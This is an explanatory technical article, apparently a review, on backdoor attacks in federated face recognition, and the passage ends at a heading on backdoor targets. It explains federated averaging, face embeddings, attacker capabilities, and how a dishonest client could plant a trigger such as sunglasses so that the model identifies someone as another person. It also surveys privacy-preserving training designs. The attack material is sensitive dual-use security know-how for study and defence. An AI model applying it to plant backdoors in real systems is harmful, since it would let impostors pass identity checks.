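# Backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning for face recognition

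## Face recognition, federated learning and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate parties. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* while at Google, where they wanted to learn from the photos and typing on people's phones without collecting either. Face recognition is a natural use for the method because a face image identifies a person and a central store of such images is a single target for thieves. Muhammed, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), in *Federated Learning for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Facial Recognition*, trace the interest in federated face models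 to that risk and to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

In federated learning, the server never sees the data behind an update, so a dishonest client can plant a backdoor during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the picture contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. For example, a shared face model might identify everyone correctly until somebody puts on a particular pair of sunglasses, and then identify that person as a colleague with access to the building. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first backdoors in neural networks to 2017, and *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) dates the first in federated learning to 2018.

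### From a face image to a decision

Most face models turn an image into a face embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for other pictures of the same person and far from those for anyone else. An early and clear example is the Google system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, describe. A neural network takes a tight crop of the face and outputs 128 numbers, scaled so that the list, read as a vector, has length one. Training works on triplets: an image $a$ of one person, a second image $p$ of that person, and an image $n$ of someone else. The network $f$ learns to satisfy

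$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2,$$

where the margin $\alpha$, set to 0.2, keeps different people apart by more than a hair's breadth. Because every vector has length one, the squared distance between two embeddings runs from 0 to 4 and equals $2-2\cos\theta$, with $\theta$ the angle between them. Distance and angle therefore carry the same information, and later work mostly uses the angle.

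Later systems also tend to be trained differently. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025), a face model from ByteDance, follows the now common approach of training the network as a classifier over a fixed list of people. Each person on the list has a learned vector, called a class embedding, and training pulls every image towards its own person's vector and away from the others by a set margin. The finished system has to handle people who were never on the list. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the network is trained to classify known people but is usually tested on whether two pictures show the same person, known or not.

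Face models serve several tasks, and a backdoor means something different in each. In closed-set identification, the model matches a picture to one person on a fixed list known from training. An office system trained on twenty employees outputs one of their names for any face, including a visitor's. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, argue that real systems cannot assume everyone in front of the camera is on the list, and must be able to reject strangers.

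Verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person, including people who were not in the training data. At a passport gate, the system computes one embedding from the passport photo and one from the camera, and accepts the traveller if the distance between them falls below a threshold. Schroff and colleagues give an example threshold of 1.1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate, the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, but it also turns away more travellers who hold their own passport. Identification can use the same comparison. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) point out in *SphereFace* that a system can name a person outside the training set by verifying the new face against each stored face.

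Attribute classification predicts a property of a face, such as whether the hair is blond, rather than the person's identity. This is a much coarser decision than in the other two tasks. An attacker can make a two-way classifier err by pushing images across a single boundary, whereas a false match at a passport gate requires an embedding close to that of one particular person, who may not appear in the training data. A successful backdoor in a hair-colour model is therefore weak evidence that a similar attack would work on a passport gate.

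### One round of federated training

Federated training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers at Google and some two dozen other institutions, describes a typical round, which can be summarised in four steps.

1. Broadcast: the server picks the clients for round $t$ and sends each of them the current model parameters $w_t$.
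2. Local training: client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ images, often for several passes, and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. Upload: the client sends this version back, or equivalently its update $\Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$. The images stay where they are.
4. Averaging: the server combines what it received into the next global model and starts again.

The standard rule for the last step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It weights each client by the amount of data it holds:

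$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n$ is the number of images they hold together. Suppose three companies take part with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 face images. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so any change the smallest company makes to the model is reduced to a tenth of its size in the global model. Averaging therefore dilutes dishonest updates as well as honest ones. However, the server relies on clients to report how much data they have, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, warn that a client can lie about this to gain influence. If the smallest company claimed 9,000 images, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

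Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not necessarily produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The broadcast gives every client the same starting parameters in each round.

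### Clients whose data differ

The simplest theory of federated learning assumes that every client's data are a random sample from one common pool (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Real clients hardly ever meet this condition. Data that differ in kind from client to client are called non-IID, and for faces the difference is extreme, since each client may hold pictures of different people. Avent and colleagues list five ways in which clients can differ: the mix of labels, how the same label looks, which label the same input receives, the inputs themselves, and the quantity of data. As an example of a skewed mix of labels, they note that a given person's face appears in only a few places in the world.

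Uneven data across clients can greatly slow training. McMahan and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 clients in two ways, once at random and once so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With the same network and local training (20 passes per round in small batches), the random split took 18 rounds to reach 99% test accuracy and the two-digit split took 173. However, uneven data do not always slow training. In a text-prediction task with one client for each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays, the natural split reached its target in 41 rounds and a random, balanced split took 192, perhaps because a few roles have many lines to learn from.

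Face data can be split more unevenly than two digits per client. Muhammed and colleagues describe DPFedFace, a federated system for devices that each hold only their owner's face. Training an ordinary classifier on such a device teaches it almost nothing, because it can classify every local image correctly by always outputting the owner's name. Non-IID data also make a dishonest client harder to spot, because honest clients that train on different people also send different updates, so an unusual update does not prove an attack.

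How much harm a single client can do depends on how many other clients there are. Federated learning is cross-silo when the clients are a few large organisations and cross-device when they are very many phones or similar devices. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Few large clients (cross-silo) | Very many small clients (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical client | a hospital, bank or company | a phone |
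| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in a round | most or all of them | 50 to 5,000 devices |
| Rounds open to one client | potentially every round | probably one in the whole training |
| Weight of one dishonest client | potentially enormous | possibly negligible |

The best-known systems in actual use are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). Academic experiments usually use simulated clients rather than real phones or hospitals. Researchers divide a public dataset among these clients, run them on their own machines and choose how many are malicious. An experiment with ten clients, one of them malicious and present in every round, provides some evidence about a consortium of companies but very little about a system with a hundred million phones.

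### What makes an attack a backdoor

A backdoor has two aims. On clean images the model should behave as it would have without the attack, and on images with the trigger it should produce the target, the wrong output that the attacker has chosen. Guo and colleagues write this down for ordinary, central training as a single loss with two parts. In slightly simplified notation, the parameters of the backdoored model are

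$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in D_p}L\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),t\big)\right].$$

$D$ is the set of clean images $x$ with their correct labels $y$. $D_p$ is a smaller set of images. The attacker adds the trigger to each of these with the operation $\varphi$ and labels it as the target $t$. $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the label. The first sum is small when the model labels clean faces correctly, and the second is small when it labels triggered faces as $t$. A large network has enough capacity to do both, so ordinary training finds parameters that do.

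In central training, the attacker adds $D_p$ to the training set and the developer unknowingly minimises the whole sum. Nguyen and colleagues give a loss of the same form for federated learning, but there a dishonest client can minimise the sum only on its own data. The server then averages the result with updates from clients that have not trained on the trigger, and the backdoor must survive this averaging to affect anyone else.

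Each aim has its own measure. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that produce the target output:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{x\in\tilde D:\ f_\theta(\varphi(x))=t\}}{|\tilde D|},$$

where $\tilde D$ is the set of test images that receive the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger; much of the federated literature calls it main task accuracy. Li and colleagues note that researchers usually report how clean accuracy changes under the attack. A clean accuracy of 92% means little until one knows whether the same training without the attacker would have reached 93% or 99%.

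Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from $\tilde D$, because including them inflates the attack success rate. If the target is "blond" and half of the test portraits show blond people, an accurate model with no backdoor scores 50% on the full set. With ten equally common classes, including the target class adds 10 points, and with a thousand people it hardly matters. The inflation is therefore greatest in attribute classification. Even with these images excluded, a model will misclassify some untriggered faces as the target, and that error rate is the baseline against which to measure the attack.

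Attack success rate and clean accuracy are defined differently for verification, because the system outputs a yes or no about a pair of images. The attack succeeds when the system accepts a pair that shows two different people, one of them with the trigger. Clean accuracy becomes either the share of correct decisions on untriggered pairs or the share of genuine pairs accepted at a fixed false accept rate. Both measures depend on the decision threshold, so an attack success rate for verification cannot be interpreted unless the threshold is also reported.

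### Neighbouring attacks

Label flipping is the attack most similar to a backdoor. A client might relabel every picture of Anna as Ben and train on the result. If the attack works, the shared model mistakes Anna for Ben in all her pictures, and anyone who tests it on Anna will notice. With a backdoor, the model recognises Anna until she puts on the sunglasses. The literature does not always distinguish the two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, classify relabelling all images of dogs as cats as a "semantic" backdoor, although it involves no trigger and the error appears on ordinary pictures. Attack success rates from such experiments measure a different kind of damage, which is easier to notice than a backdoor's.

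Other attackers want the model to fail. They send updates that lower its overall accuracy or prevent training from converging. Avent and colleagues call these untargeted attacks and observe that there is no sharp line between them and targeted ones. For example, if any pair of glasses triggered a face recognition backdoor, and one person in five wore glasses, the backdoor would activate on a fifth of all ordinary images, and the loss of clean accuracy would reveal it. A trigger that occurs naturally in photographs therefore has to be rare or specific for the backdoor to stay hidden.

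Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a trained model err. The attacker computes a small change to an image, often invisible to a person, that exploits an existing weakness and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies this as evasion, separate from poisoning (the corruption of training) and from attacks on privacy. An adversarial example against a face system usually requires a computation on the image or the model at the time of use, whereas a backdoor trigger is ready in advance and works for whoever wears it. Federated learning makes both attacks easier because every participating client receives the model's parameters and can study them.

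### What a dishonest client sees, controls and cannot touch

Nearly all research on federated backdoors assumes an attacker who controls one or more clients and an honest server. In the usual setting, as Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker sees everything on its own clients: their data, their local training and the global model the server sends. A phone that takes part only once receives a single version of that model, which is out of date a round later, whereas a company that takes part throughout can follow the training and adapt its attack.

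An attacker can control at most what happens on the client before the upload. The weakest attacker can change only the local images and labels, and the training software runs as normal. A stronger one can also alter the training itself, such as the number of passes or the loss, or edit the parameters directly before sending them. Avent and colleagues treat changing the data as a special case of changing the update, since bad data affect the server only through the update they produce. They suspect that changing the data is the weaker method, but it may be possible on more clients, since a person can hold doctored photographs on a phone without being able to tamper with the training software. An attacker with several clients can also coordinate them.

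The attacker cannot control the server, its averaging rule, its choice of clients for each round, or the data and training of honest clients. Some studies assume a stronger attacker. Li and colleagues call an adversary "powerful" if it also has extra datasets or knows how many clients there are, and a result that depends on such knowledge is weaker evidence about a real system. If the server were corrupt, inserting a backdoor would be trivial, since whoever runs the averaging can put any behaviour into the model.

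The defender in these studies is normally the server. It has access to the global model and each client's update, but not to the face images. It can replace plain averaging with robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of malicious updates. If the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of their updates, the server cannot inspect individual updates.

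### The face datasets

Four public collections recur in the experiments.

- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair colour and glasses, as well as for identity.
- VGGFace2 holds many pictures of each person across poses and ages, and researchers use it mainly to train recognition models.
- YouTube Faces consists of video clips of people, and its standard test asks whether two clips show the same person.
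- LFW, short for Labeled Faces in the Wild, is the classic verification test, made up of pairs of photographs taken outside the laboratory.

Accuracy on LFW has long been close to its ceiling. Schroff and colleagues reached 99.63% on it in 2015, compared with 95.12% on YouTube Faces. Unchanged accuracy on LFW is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor or a defence has left a model undamaged. Experiments on the same dataset can also involve different tasks. CelebA can be used to recognise people or to classify their hair, and YouTube Faces can be used for closed-set identification by training and testing on the same people. Muhammed and colleagues declined to rank federated face systems by performance because the systems distribute data across clients differently and the field has no common benchmark.

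## How federated face recognition represents and shares identity

A face model trained as a classifier has an embedding network and a final layer that holds one class embedding per person. FedAvg would send both to every client. This is harmless for a digit classifier, whose final layer holds one vector per digit, but in a face model it would give every client a vector representing each person.

### Why class embeddings are sensitive

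Training pulls the embeddings of all Anna's pictures towards her class embedding, so it ends up close to their average. For this reason, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) treat the final layer as a list of mean embeddings in *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters*. Anyone who has the embedding network and Anna's vector can look for her in a photo collection by checking which faces have embeddings close to that vector. A verification system may also use the vector as its stored reference for her, in which case the vector works like a password she cannot change. Kaga, Suzuki and Takahashi (2023), in *IPFed*, warn that a server could use class embeddings to reconstruct training images by model inversion, which works backwards from a model's output to a likely input.

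The final layer also grows with the number of people. Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, calculate that with embeddings of 128 numbers, a final layer for ten million people would have 1.28 billion parameters, compared with about 24 million in the embedding network they trained. A phone could hardly download such a layer every round, even if everyone represented in it had consented.

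One remedy is to keep each class embedding on the client that holds the person's pictures. A company with thousands of faces can still train well enough this way, but a phone with only its owner's selfies cannot, because training requires other people's faces for comparison.

### How training on one person collapses the model

A classifier learns from positive examples (Anna's picture should land near Anna's vector) and from negative ones (it should land far from Ben's). For a picture $x$ of Anna, with $f$ the embedding network, $w_A$ and $w_B$ the two class embeddings and $d$ the distance between two points, a simple loss is

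$$\underbrace{d\big(f(x),w_A\big)^2}_{\text{pull}}+\underbrace{\max\{0,\ \nu-d\big(f(x),w_B\big)\}^2}_{\text{push}} .$$

The push disappears once Anna's picture is further than the margin $\nu$ from Ben's vector.

Suppose there are only two clients, Anna's phone and Ben's phone, and each holds only its owner's pictures and class embedding. Anna's phone can compute the pull but not the push, because it lacks $w_B$. Ben's phone likewise lacks $w_A$. Now let the network output the same point $c$ for every image, and let $w_A=w_B=c$. Both phones then compute a loss of zero, the minimum, but the distance between Anna and Ben is also zero, so the system accepts each of them as the other at any threshold. With the push included and a margin of 0.7, every picture would add $0.7^2=0.49$ to the loss, and training would move away from this solution.

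The loss on both phones would also be zero if the network mapped all of Anna's images to one point and all of Ben's to another. However, the network can collapse to a constant output without learning anything about faces, and neither phone's loss pushes the two people's embeddings apart.

Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of object. When each client held pictures of a single kind and training used only the pull, their two networks reached 10.7% and 9.8% accuracy, about what guessing would achieve. The same networks reached 88.4% and 92.4% with ordinary central training.

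### Keeping people apart at the server

The remedy that Yu and colleagues proposed, Federated Averaging with Spreadout (FedAwS), moves the push to the server. Each client sends its class embedding along with its update to the network. The server averages the networks as usual but keeps the class embeddings separate, and then takes a step to reduce the penalty

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}\max\{0,\ \nu-d(w_c,w_{c'})\}^2 ,$$

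which is positive whenever two people's vectors are closer than $\nu$. If Anna's and Ben's vectors are 0.2 apart and the margin is 0.7, the pair contributes $0.5^2=0.25$ in each direction, and the server moves them apart. It then returns to each client only that client's own vector.

Separating the class embeddings can also separate pictures of different people, provided that pictures lie close to their own class embeddings on average. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between any two class embeddings, and $\bar d$ the average distance between a picture's embedding and the correct class embedding. A picture of Anna can be as close to Ben's class embedding as to hers only if it lies at least $m/2$ from hers. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, this happens with probability at most $2\bar d/m$. If pictures lie 0.05 from their own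 class embeddings on average and no two class embeddings are closer than 1, the model misidentifies at most 10% of pictures. The clients reduce $\bar d$, and the server keeps $m$ large.

None of the following tests used faces. On CIFAR-10, FedAwS reached 86.3% and 92.4% accuracy, close or equal to central training. A simpler method, giving each class a fixed random vector, reached 83.3% and 92.1%, because a few random vectors in 64 dimensions are already nearly at right angles. The simpler method failed with many classes. On a set of product descriptions with 670,091 labels, it put the right label first in 4.3% of cases, against 33.1% for FedAwS and 35.2% for central training. On Wikipedia articles with 325,056 labels, FedAwS fell well short of central training, with 37.2% against 54.1%.

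*FedFace* (Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain, 2021) applied the method to face verification, using images of 10,000 people from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The server first trained a network centrally on 9,000 of these people, as a company might with public images. Each of the other 1,000 people was assigned a simulated phone holding all of their pictures. Each phone used the pretrained network to compute the average embedding of its owner's pictures, which served as the starting class embedding. Training then ran for 200 rounds.

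Aggarwal and colleagues tested FedFace on LFW and on two harder benchmarks, IJB-A and IJB-C, which mix photographs with video frames. For the harder two, they report the true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. On IJB-C, federated training raised the true accept rate from 84.78% to 88.21%, while central training on the same 1,000 people raised it to 88.76%. FedFace therefore achieved about 86% of the gain from pooling the pictures, on both IJB-C and IJB-A. LFW accuracy rose from 99.15% to 99.28%, too small a change to conclude much from.

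Their tests also confirm that collapse can make a good model much less accurate. Training with FedAvg on positive examples alone reduced the true accept rate on IJB-C from 84.78% to 14.04%. FedFace without the spreading step reached only 25.40%. Starting from average embeddings had almost no effect on final accuracy, but it cut the number of rounds from 450 to 200.

Conditions in the experiment are more favourable than in a real network of phones. All 1,000 phones take part in every round, whereas a real phone may take part only once. The new people also make up only a tenth of the training set, and they come from the same collection as the other nine tenths.

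The server receives every client's exact class embedding. Muhammed and colleagues credit FedFace with differential privacy in their review, but the method adds no noise. Secure aggregation could hide the individual network updates but not the class embeddings, because the server needs each embedding separately to push them apart. Clients never receive each other's class embeddings, so a dishonest client has no ready-made vector to target when trying to imitate a particular person.

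### Hiding class embeddings from the server

One way to keep class embeddings from the server is to choose separate targets in advance, so that nobody has to push them apart. Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings*, did this in a system from Qualcomm called FedUV. The server gives each phone a unique number of 32 bits. The phone appends at least 32 random bits of its own and feeds the result to an error-correcting code, a standard method for turning messages into longer strings (codewords) that differ from one another in many places. The phone keeps its codeword $v$, a list of $c$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and trains the model so that its output $z(x)$ for the owner's face matches it. The loss is

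$$\max\Big\{0,\ 1-\tfrac1c\,v^\top z(x)\Big\}.$$

The longest code used has codewords of 511 entries, and any two differ in at least 175. An output that matches Anna's codeword perfectly scores 1 against hers and at most 0.32 against anyone else's. Collapse would no longer give a loss of zero, because no single output can match both Anna's codeword and Ben's.

Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on faces using 1,000 people from CelebA, with 20 small training pictures of each. FedUV performed about as well as FedAwS, and ordinary federated training with shared class embeddings beat both in most cases. All the methods accepted more than 80% of genuine users at false accept rates below 10%. A system that admits up to one impostor in ten would not be secure enough for a passport gate, so the experiment is more useful for comparing training methods than for showing that any of them produces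 a usable verifier. The secrecy of the codewords is also limited, because a successfully trained model outputs Anna's codeword whenever it receives her picture. Anyone with the finished model and a photograph of her can therefore work out her codeword.

Kaga and colleagues, at Hitachi, object that codewords assigned at random ignore how similar people look. Their system, IPFed, keeps the spreading step of FedFace but disguises the vectors. In each round a second server, the parameter server, generates a random rotation $R$ (strictly, an orthonormal matrix, which may also include a reflection) and sends it to all clients but not to the server that runs the training. Each client uploads $Rw$ in place of its class embedding $w$. The training server spreads the rotated vectors and returns them, and each client undoes the rotation. This works because rotation leaves distances unchanged:

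$$\|Rw_A-Rw_B\|^2=(w_A-w_B)^\top R^\top R\,(w_A-w_B)=\|w_A-w_B\|^2 ,$$

since $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. The spreading penalty depends only on distances, so the training server does the same work as in FedFace without learning where anyone's vector lies.

The training server learns how far apart the vectors are, so it could tell that two clients' owners look alike. Every client also knows $R$, so a single client could expose everyone's class embedding for that round by passing $R$ to the training server. Kaga and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an attacker can read the data of only one party and that all parties follow the protocol. The second assumption also rules out any client that would plant a backdoor. They argue that the system resists reconstruction attacks but did not test it against any.

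They repeated the FedFace experiment with the same split of 9,000 and 1,000 people. The table gives true accept rates as percentages at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

| Training | IJB-A, Aggarwal and colleagues | IJB-C, Aggarwal and colleagues | IJB-A, Kaga and colleagues | IJB-C, Kaga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 81.43 | 84.78 | 74.21 | 80.60 |
| Central training on the 1,000 people | 84.18 | 88.76 | 77.10 | 82.71 |
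| Federated, class embeddings never change | 70.13 | 69.30 | 72.71 | 80.06 |
| FedFace | 83.79 | 88.21 | 74.76 | 79.77 |
| IPFed | – | – | 75.70 | 80.73 |

FedFace did much worse in the hands of Kaga and colleagues. On IJB-C it finished below the pretrained network it started from. IPFed and FedFace should be mathematically equivalent, yet they differ by almost one percentage point on both benchmarks, which suggests that chance and training settings account for differences of that size. IPFed's own gain over the pretrained network is 1.49 points on IJB-A and 0.13 on IJB-C. With 50 or 100 clients instead of 1,000, it scored below the pretrained network on IJB-A. The rotation therefore seems to cost no accuracy, but the benefit of training on people's phones is less certain than the original FedFace results suggest. (Class embeddings that never change did better in the Hitachi test because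 they started from each person's average and not from random values.)

### Clients that hold thousands of people

A second, unrelated system named FedFace appeared in the same year, in *Federated Face Recognition* by Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Fudan University and Tencent. They assume a few large organisations, each with face images of thousands of people. Each organisation therefore has plenty of negative examples, so it can keep its final layer private and send only the embedding network. The main difficulty is client drift: between rounds, each organisation's network moves towards what suits its own data, and the average of these networks does not work particularly well for any of them.

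Bai and colleagues reduce drift with momentum, a standard technique that adds part of the previous movement to each training step. In their version, the server computes the momentum from the shared network. If $\Theta_{r-1}$ and $\Theta_r$ are the shared network's parameters before and after round $r$, and $\eta_r$ is the learning rate, the server sends out

$$M_r=\frac{\Theta_{r-1}-\Theta_r}{\eta_r}$$

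and every organisation spreads this over its steps in the next round. All of them thus receive the same nudge in the direction that the group as a whole was taking.

The second change is in how the server sets the weights in the average. At each step it compares three sets of weights, the current one and two chosen at random. It sends the resulting networks to organisations that test them on private validation images, then moves the weights 1% of the way towards the set that scores best. An organisation cannot gain influence by overstating how many images it has, as it can under FedAvg, because the weights depend on how well the averaged network performs on ordinary faces.

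The experiments treated each of three public face collections as a separate organisation. Two contained images of about 85,000 and 94,000 people, and the third, VGGFace2, covered 9,000. A further test split each collection into four, making twelve organisations. Plain FedAvg performed clearly worse than central training, and the gap widened as the number of local steps between rounds rose from 100 to 1,600. Shared momentum closed most of the gap. With the validated weights added, the system outperformed central training on most benchmarks at all three intervals. Part of this advantage may come from the validation itself, because Bai and colleagues used half of the images in each of five benchmarks to choose the weights and tested on the other half, which came from the same source.

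When clients keep their final layers separate, two organisations may place different people in the same region of the embedding space. Neither can detect this, and better averaging does not prevent it. Meng and colleagues address the problem in PrivacyFace by having each client share roughly which regions it has occupied. A client finds the largest group of its class embeddings that lie within a fixed angle $\rho$ of one of them, averages the group, adds random noise and shares the result. The other clients then add a term to their loss that keeps the embeddings of their own people out of that region.

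The noise provides differential privacy. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one entry and any set $T$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in T]+\delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the output hardly depends on any one entry, here one person's class embedding. For a group of $|S|$ people, Meng and colleagues derive that the noise in each coordinate needs a standard deviation of at least

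$$\sigma=\frac{2}{|S|\,\varepsilon}\sqrt{(1-\cos 2\rho)\,\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

Because $|S|$ is in the denominator, the noise shrinks as the group grows. At PrivacyFace's settings ($\varepsilon=1$, $\delta\approx5\times10^{-5}$, $\rho=1.3$ radians, 512 coordinates), the largest group in one client's data had 1,773 people. For that group, the formula gives noise with a total length of about 0.11, while the average has a length of at least 0.27. For a single person, the noise would be nearly 200 times as long as the class embedding and would completely obscure it. PrivacyFace therefore shares only groups of at least 512 people, which makes it useless for a phone. Although 1.3 radians (74 degrees) is a wide angle, a region of that size in 512 dimensions covers less than a billionth of the sphere and leaves ample room for others.

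Meng and colleagues simulated four clients, one for each racial group in a public dataset, with about 7,000 people per client. The table shows true accept rates in per cent at a false accept rate of 0.01%, for two widely used training losses, CosFace and ArcFace. IJB-B is a benchmark similar to IJB-C.

| | IJB-B, CosFace | IJB-C, CosFace | IJB-B, ArcFace | IJB-C, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, nothing shared about identities | 68.09 | 70.16 | 58.62 | 60.98 |
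| PrivacyFace | 71.63 | 73.72 | 68.25 | 71.24 |
| PrivacyFace without noise | 71.62 | 73.73 | 68.57 | 71.66 |
| Central training | 77.35 | 83.20 | 71.26 | 79.74 |

The noise barely reduces accuracy. PrivacyFace's ten-point gain on IJB-C was measured with ArcFace, which performed poorly without the shared averages. Switching to CosFace without sharing averages recovers most of that gain. With CosFace, sharing them adds about 3.5 points, which is a better estimate of their contribution. On a third benchmark, which tests each racial group separately, PrivacyFace added at most 0.3 points.

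The privacy guarantee is also weaker than $\varepsilon=1$ suggests. That figure applies to one round. Over ten rounds the total is 10, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The guarantee covers only the shared averages, since the clients send their network updates without noise. The central proof also assumes the group is fixed, but the algorithm selects it from the data. If replacing one person causes the algorithm to select a different group of similar size, the average can change by much more than the proof allows.

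### Protecting people from the finished model

Even if nobody sees the class embeddings, the embedding network may have memorised something about the people whose data it was trained on. User-level differential privacy addresses this risk. It compares two datasets that differ in all of one user's data, and requires that training be almost equally likely to produce any given network from either dataset.

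Xu and colleagues, at Google, developed a training method of this kind called DP-FedEmb. Each round works as follows.

1. The system picks users at random and combines their data into groups, called virtual clients, of 32 people each.
2. Each virtual client receives the shared embedding network and adds a new final layer with random class embeddings for its own 32 people.
3. It trains both parts, discards the final layer and keeps only the change to the network.
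4. The system clips this change, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit, then adds up the changes from all groups and adds noise.

Grouping solves the collapse problem because everyone in a group serves as a negative example for the others. The method discards the final layer, so it has to add noise only to the rest of the network, whose size does not depend on the number of people. But forming the groups requires one party to hold everyone's pictures. Xu and colleagues designed the method for data already stored in a company's data centre, so it uses the federated learning algorithm without keeping images on people's devices. It protects users from whoever receives the trained network but does not protect them from the company.

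The test of DP-FedEmb used DigiFace, a collection of computer-generated faces, with 9,047 identities for training and 5,598 others for testing. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, DP-FedEmb recognised 72.37% of same-person pairs, against 75.53% for central training without privacy. This gap understates how much accuracy was lost to the noise. On the validation images, the same method scored 79.09% without noise and 72.6% with it.

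Xu and colleagues obtained $\varepsilon=3.90$ for this result by extrapolating to a system with ten million users, of whom 131,000 take part in each round. Their experiment used 2,048 per round. They acknowledge that a strong guarantee is hard to achieve with so few people without a large loss of accuracy. A bank with 9,000 customers could not get the same protection at the same accuracy. Clipping and noise also limit how far one client can shift the model, so researchers have tried them against backdoors too.

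### What each design reveals

The table shows what each party can learn about identities. In all the designs except DP-FedEmb, the server also receives each client's network update unless secure aggregation hides it. These updates can leak information about faces.

| Design | What the server receives about identities | What other clients receive about identities |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with a shared final layer | every class embedding | every class embedding |
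| FedAwS and the FedFace of Aggarwal and colleagues | every class embedding | nothing directly |
| FedUV | the number it assigned to each user, but no codeword | nothing directly |
| IPFed | rotated class embeddings, and so the distances between people; the parameter server receives none | the rotation, but no class embeddings |
| FedFace of Bai and colleagues | no class embeddings; scores from private validation images | no class embeddings; validating clients receive trial networks |
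| PrivacyFace | noisy averages of at least 512 people | the same noisy averages |
| DP-FedEmb | all images, since one party holds them | only the finished network, with noise |

In FedAwS and FedFace, the server moves Anna's vector away from the vectors closest to it, so the vector it returns to her phone indirectly contains a little information about other people's. Kaga and colleagues consider this too little to reveal another person's vector, but they report no experiment that tests this.

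### Systems since 2022

Most later researchers looked for new sources of negative examples. According to *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025), FedGC's developers noticed that the local task is too easy for clients with few people, because a model can push the class embeddings to right angles without learning much about faces. FedGC corrects this with a term that compares people across clients. Muhammed and colleagues report that it can match central training. They also describe AdaFedFR (2024), which uses the features of public identities as negative examples and outperforms earlier systems in fewer than three rounds of communication.

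In *Federated Learning Method for Preserving Privacy in Face Recognition System*, Solomon and Woubie (2024) train a generative network on CelebA and use it to produce artificial impostors on each phone, so no client needs a real stranger's face or class embedding. The shared model performed almost as well as the phones' individual models, though the gap was larger with secure aggregation. Secure aggregation should return the same sum as plain addition, so the extra loss probably comes from their implementation.

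Other groups have focused on privacy. DPFedFace (2024), which Muhammed and colleagues also review, removes the coarse visual structure from each image and adds noise to what remains. Its developers say it prevents an attacker from reconstructing faces from the uploaded class embeddings. A 2025 study in the same review found that differential privacy lowers accuracy by different amounts for different demographic groups, so an average accuracy figure can hide a larger loss for some groups.

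*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) presents another way to compare people without pooling their embeddings. Hospitals jointly train a network on patients' faces, then use a privacy-preserving protocol to compute the distances between patients at different hospitals. The system kept at least 90% of the central version's performance in every setting tested. It recognises syndromes rather than people, but the spreading step in FedFace also needs only distances to decide which people are too close.

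Some recent work on private face recognition does not use federated learning. In *DecoyFace* (2026), the client disguises each image before sending it, and the server trains both the embedding network and the final layer with the true identity labels. The server therefore holds every class embedding again, and privacy depends on the disguise.

Few of these systems have come close to practical use. Muhammed and colleagues review mostly studies that rely on public datasets, but they list one 2022 framework for industrial devices that its developers tested partly on a private dataset. They name malicious clients as an open problem for the field, along with uneven data, fairness and communication overhead.

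## What a backdoor can make a face system do

The harm a backdoor does depends on the target the attacker has chosen. Face systems offer five main kinds.

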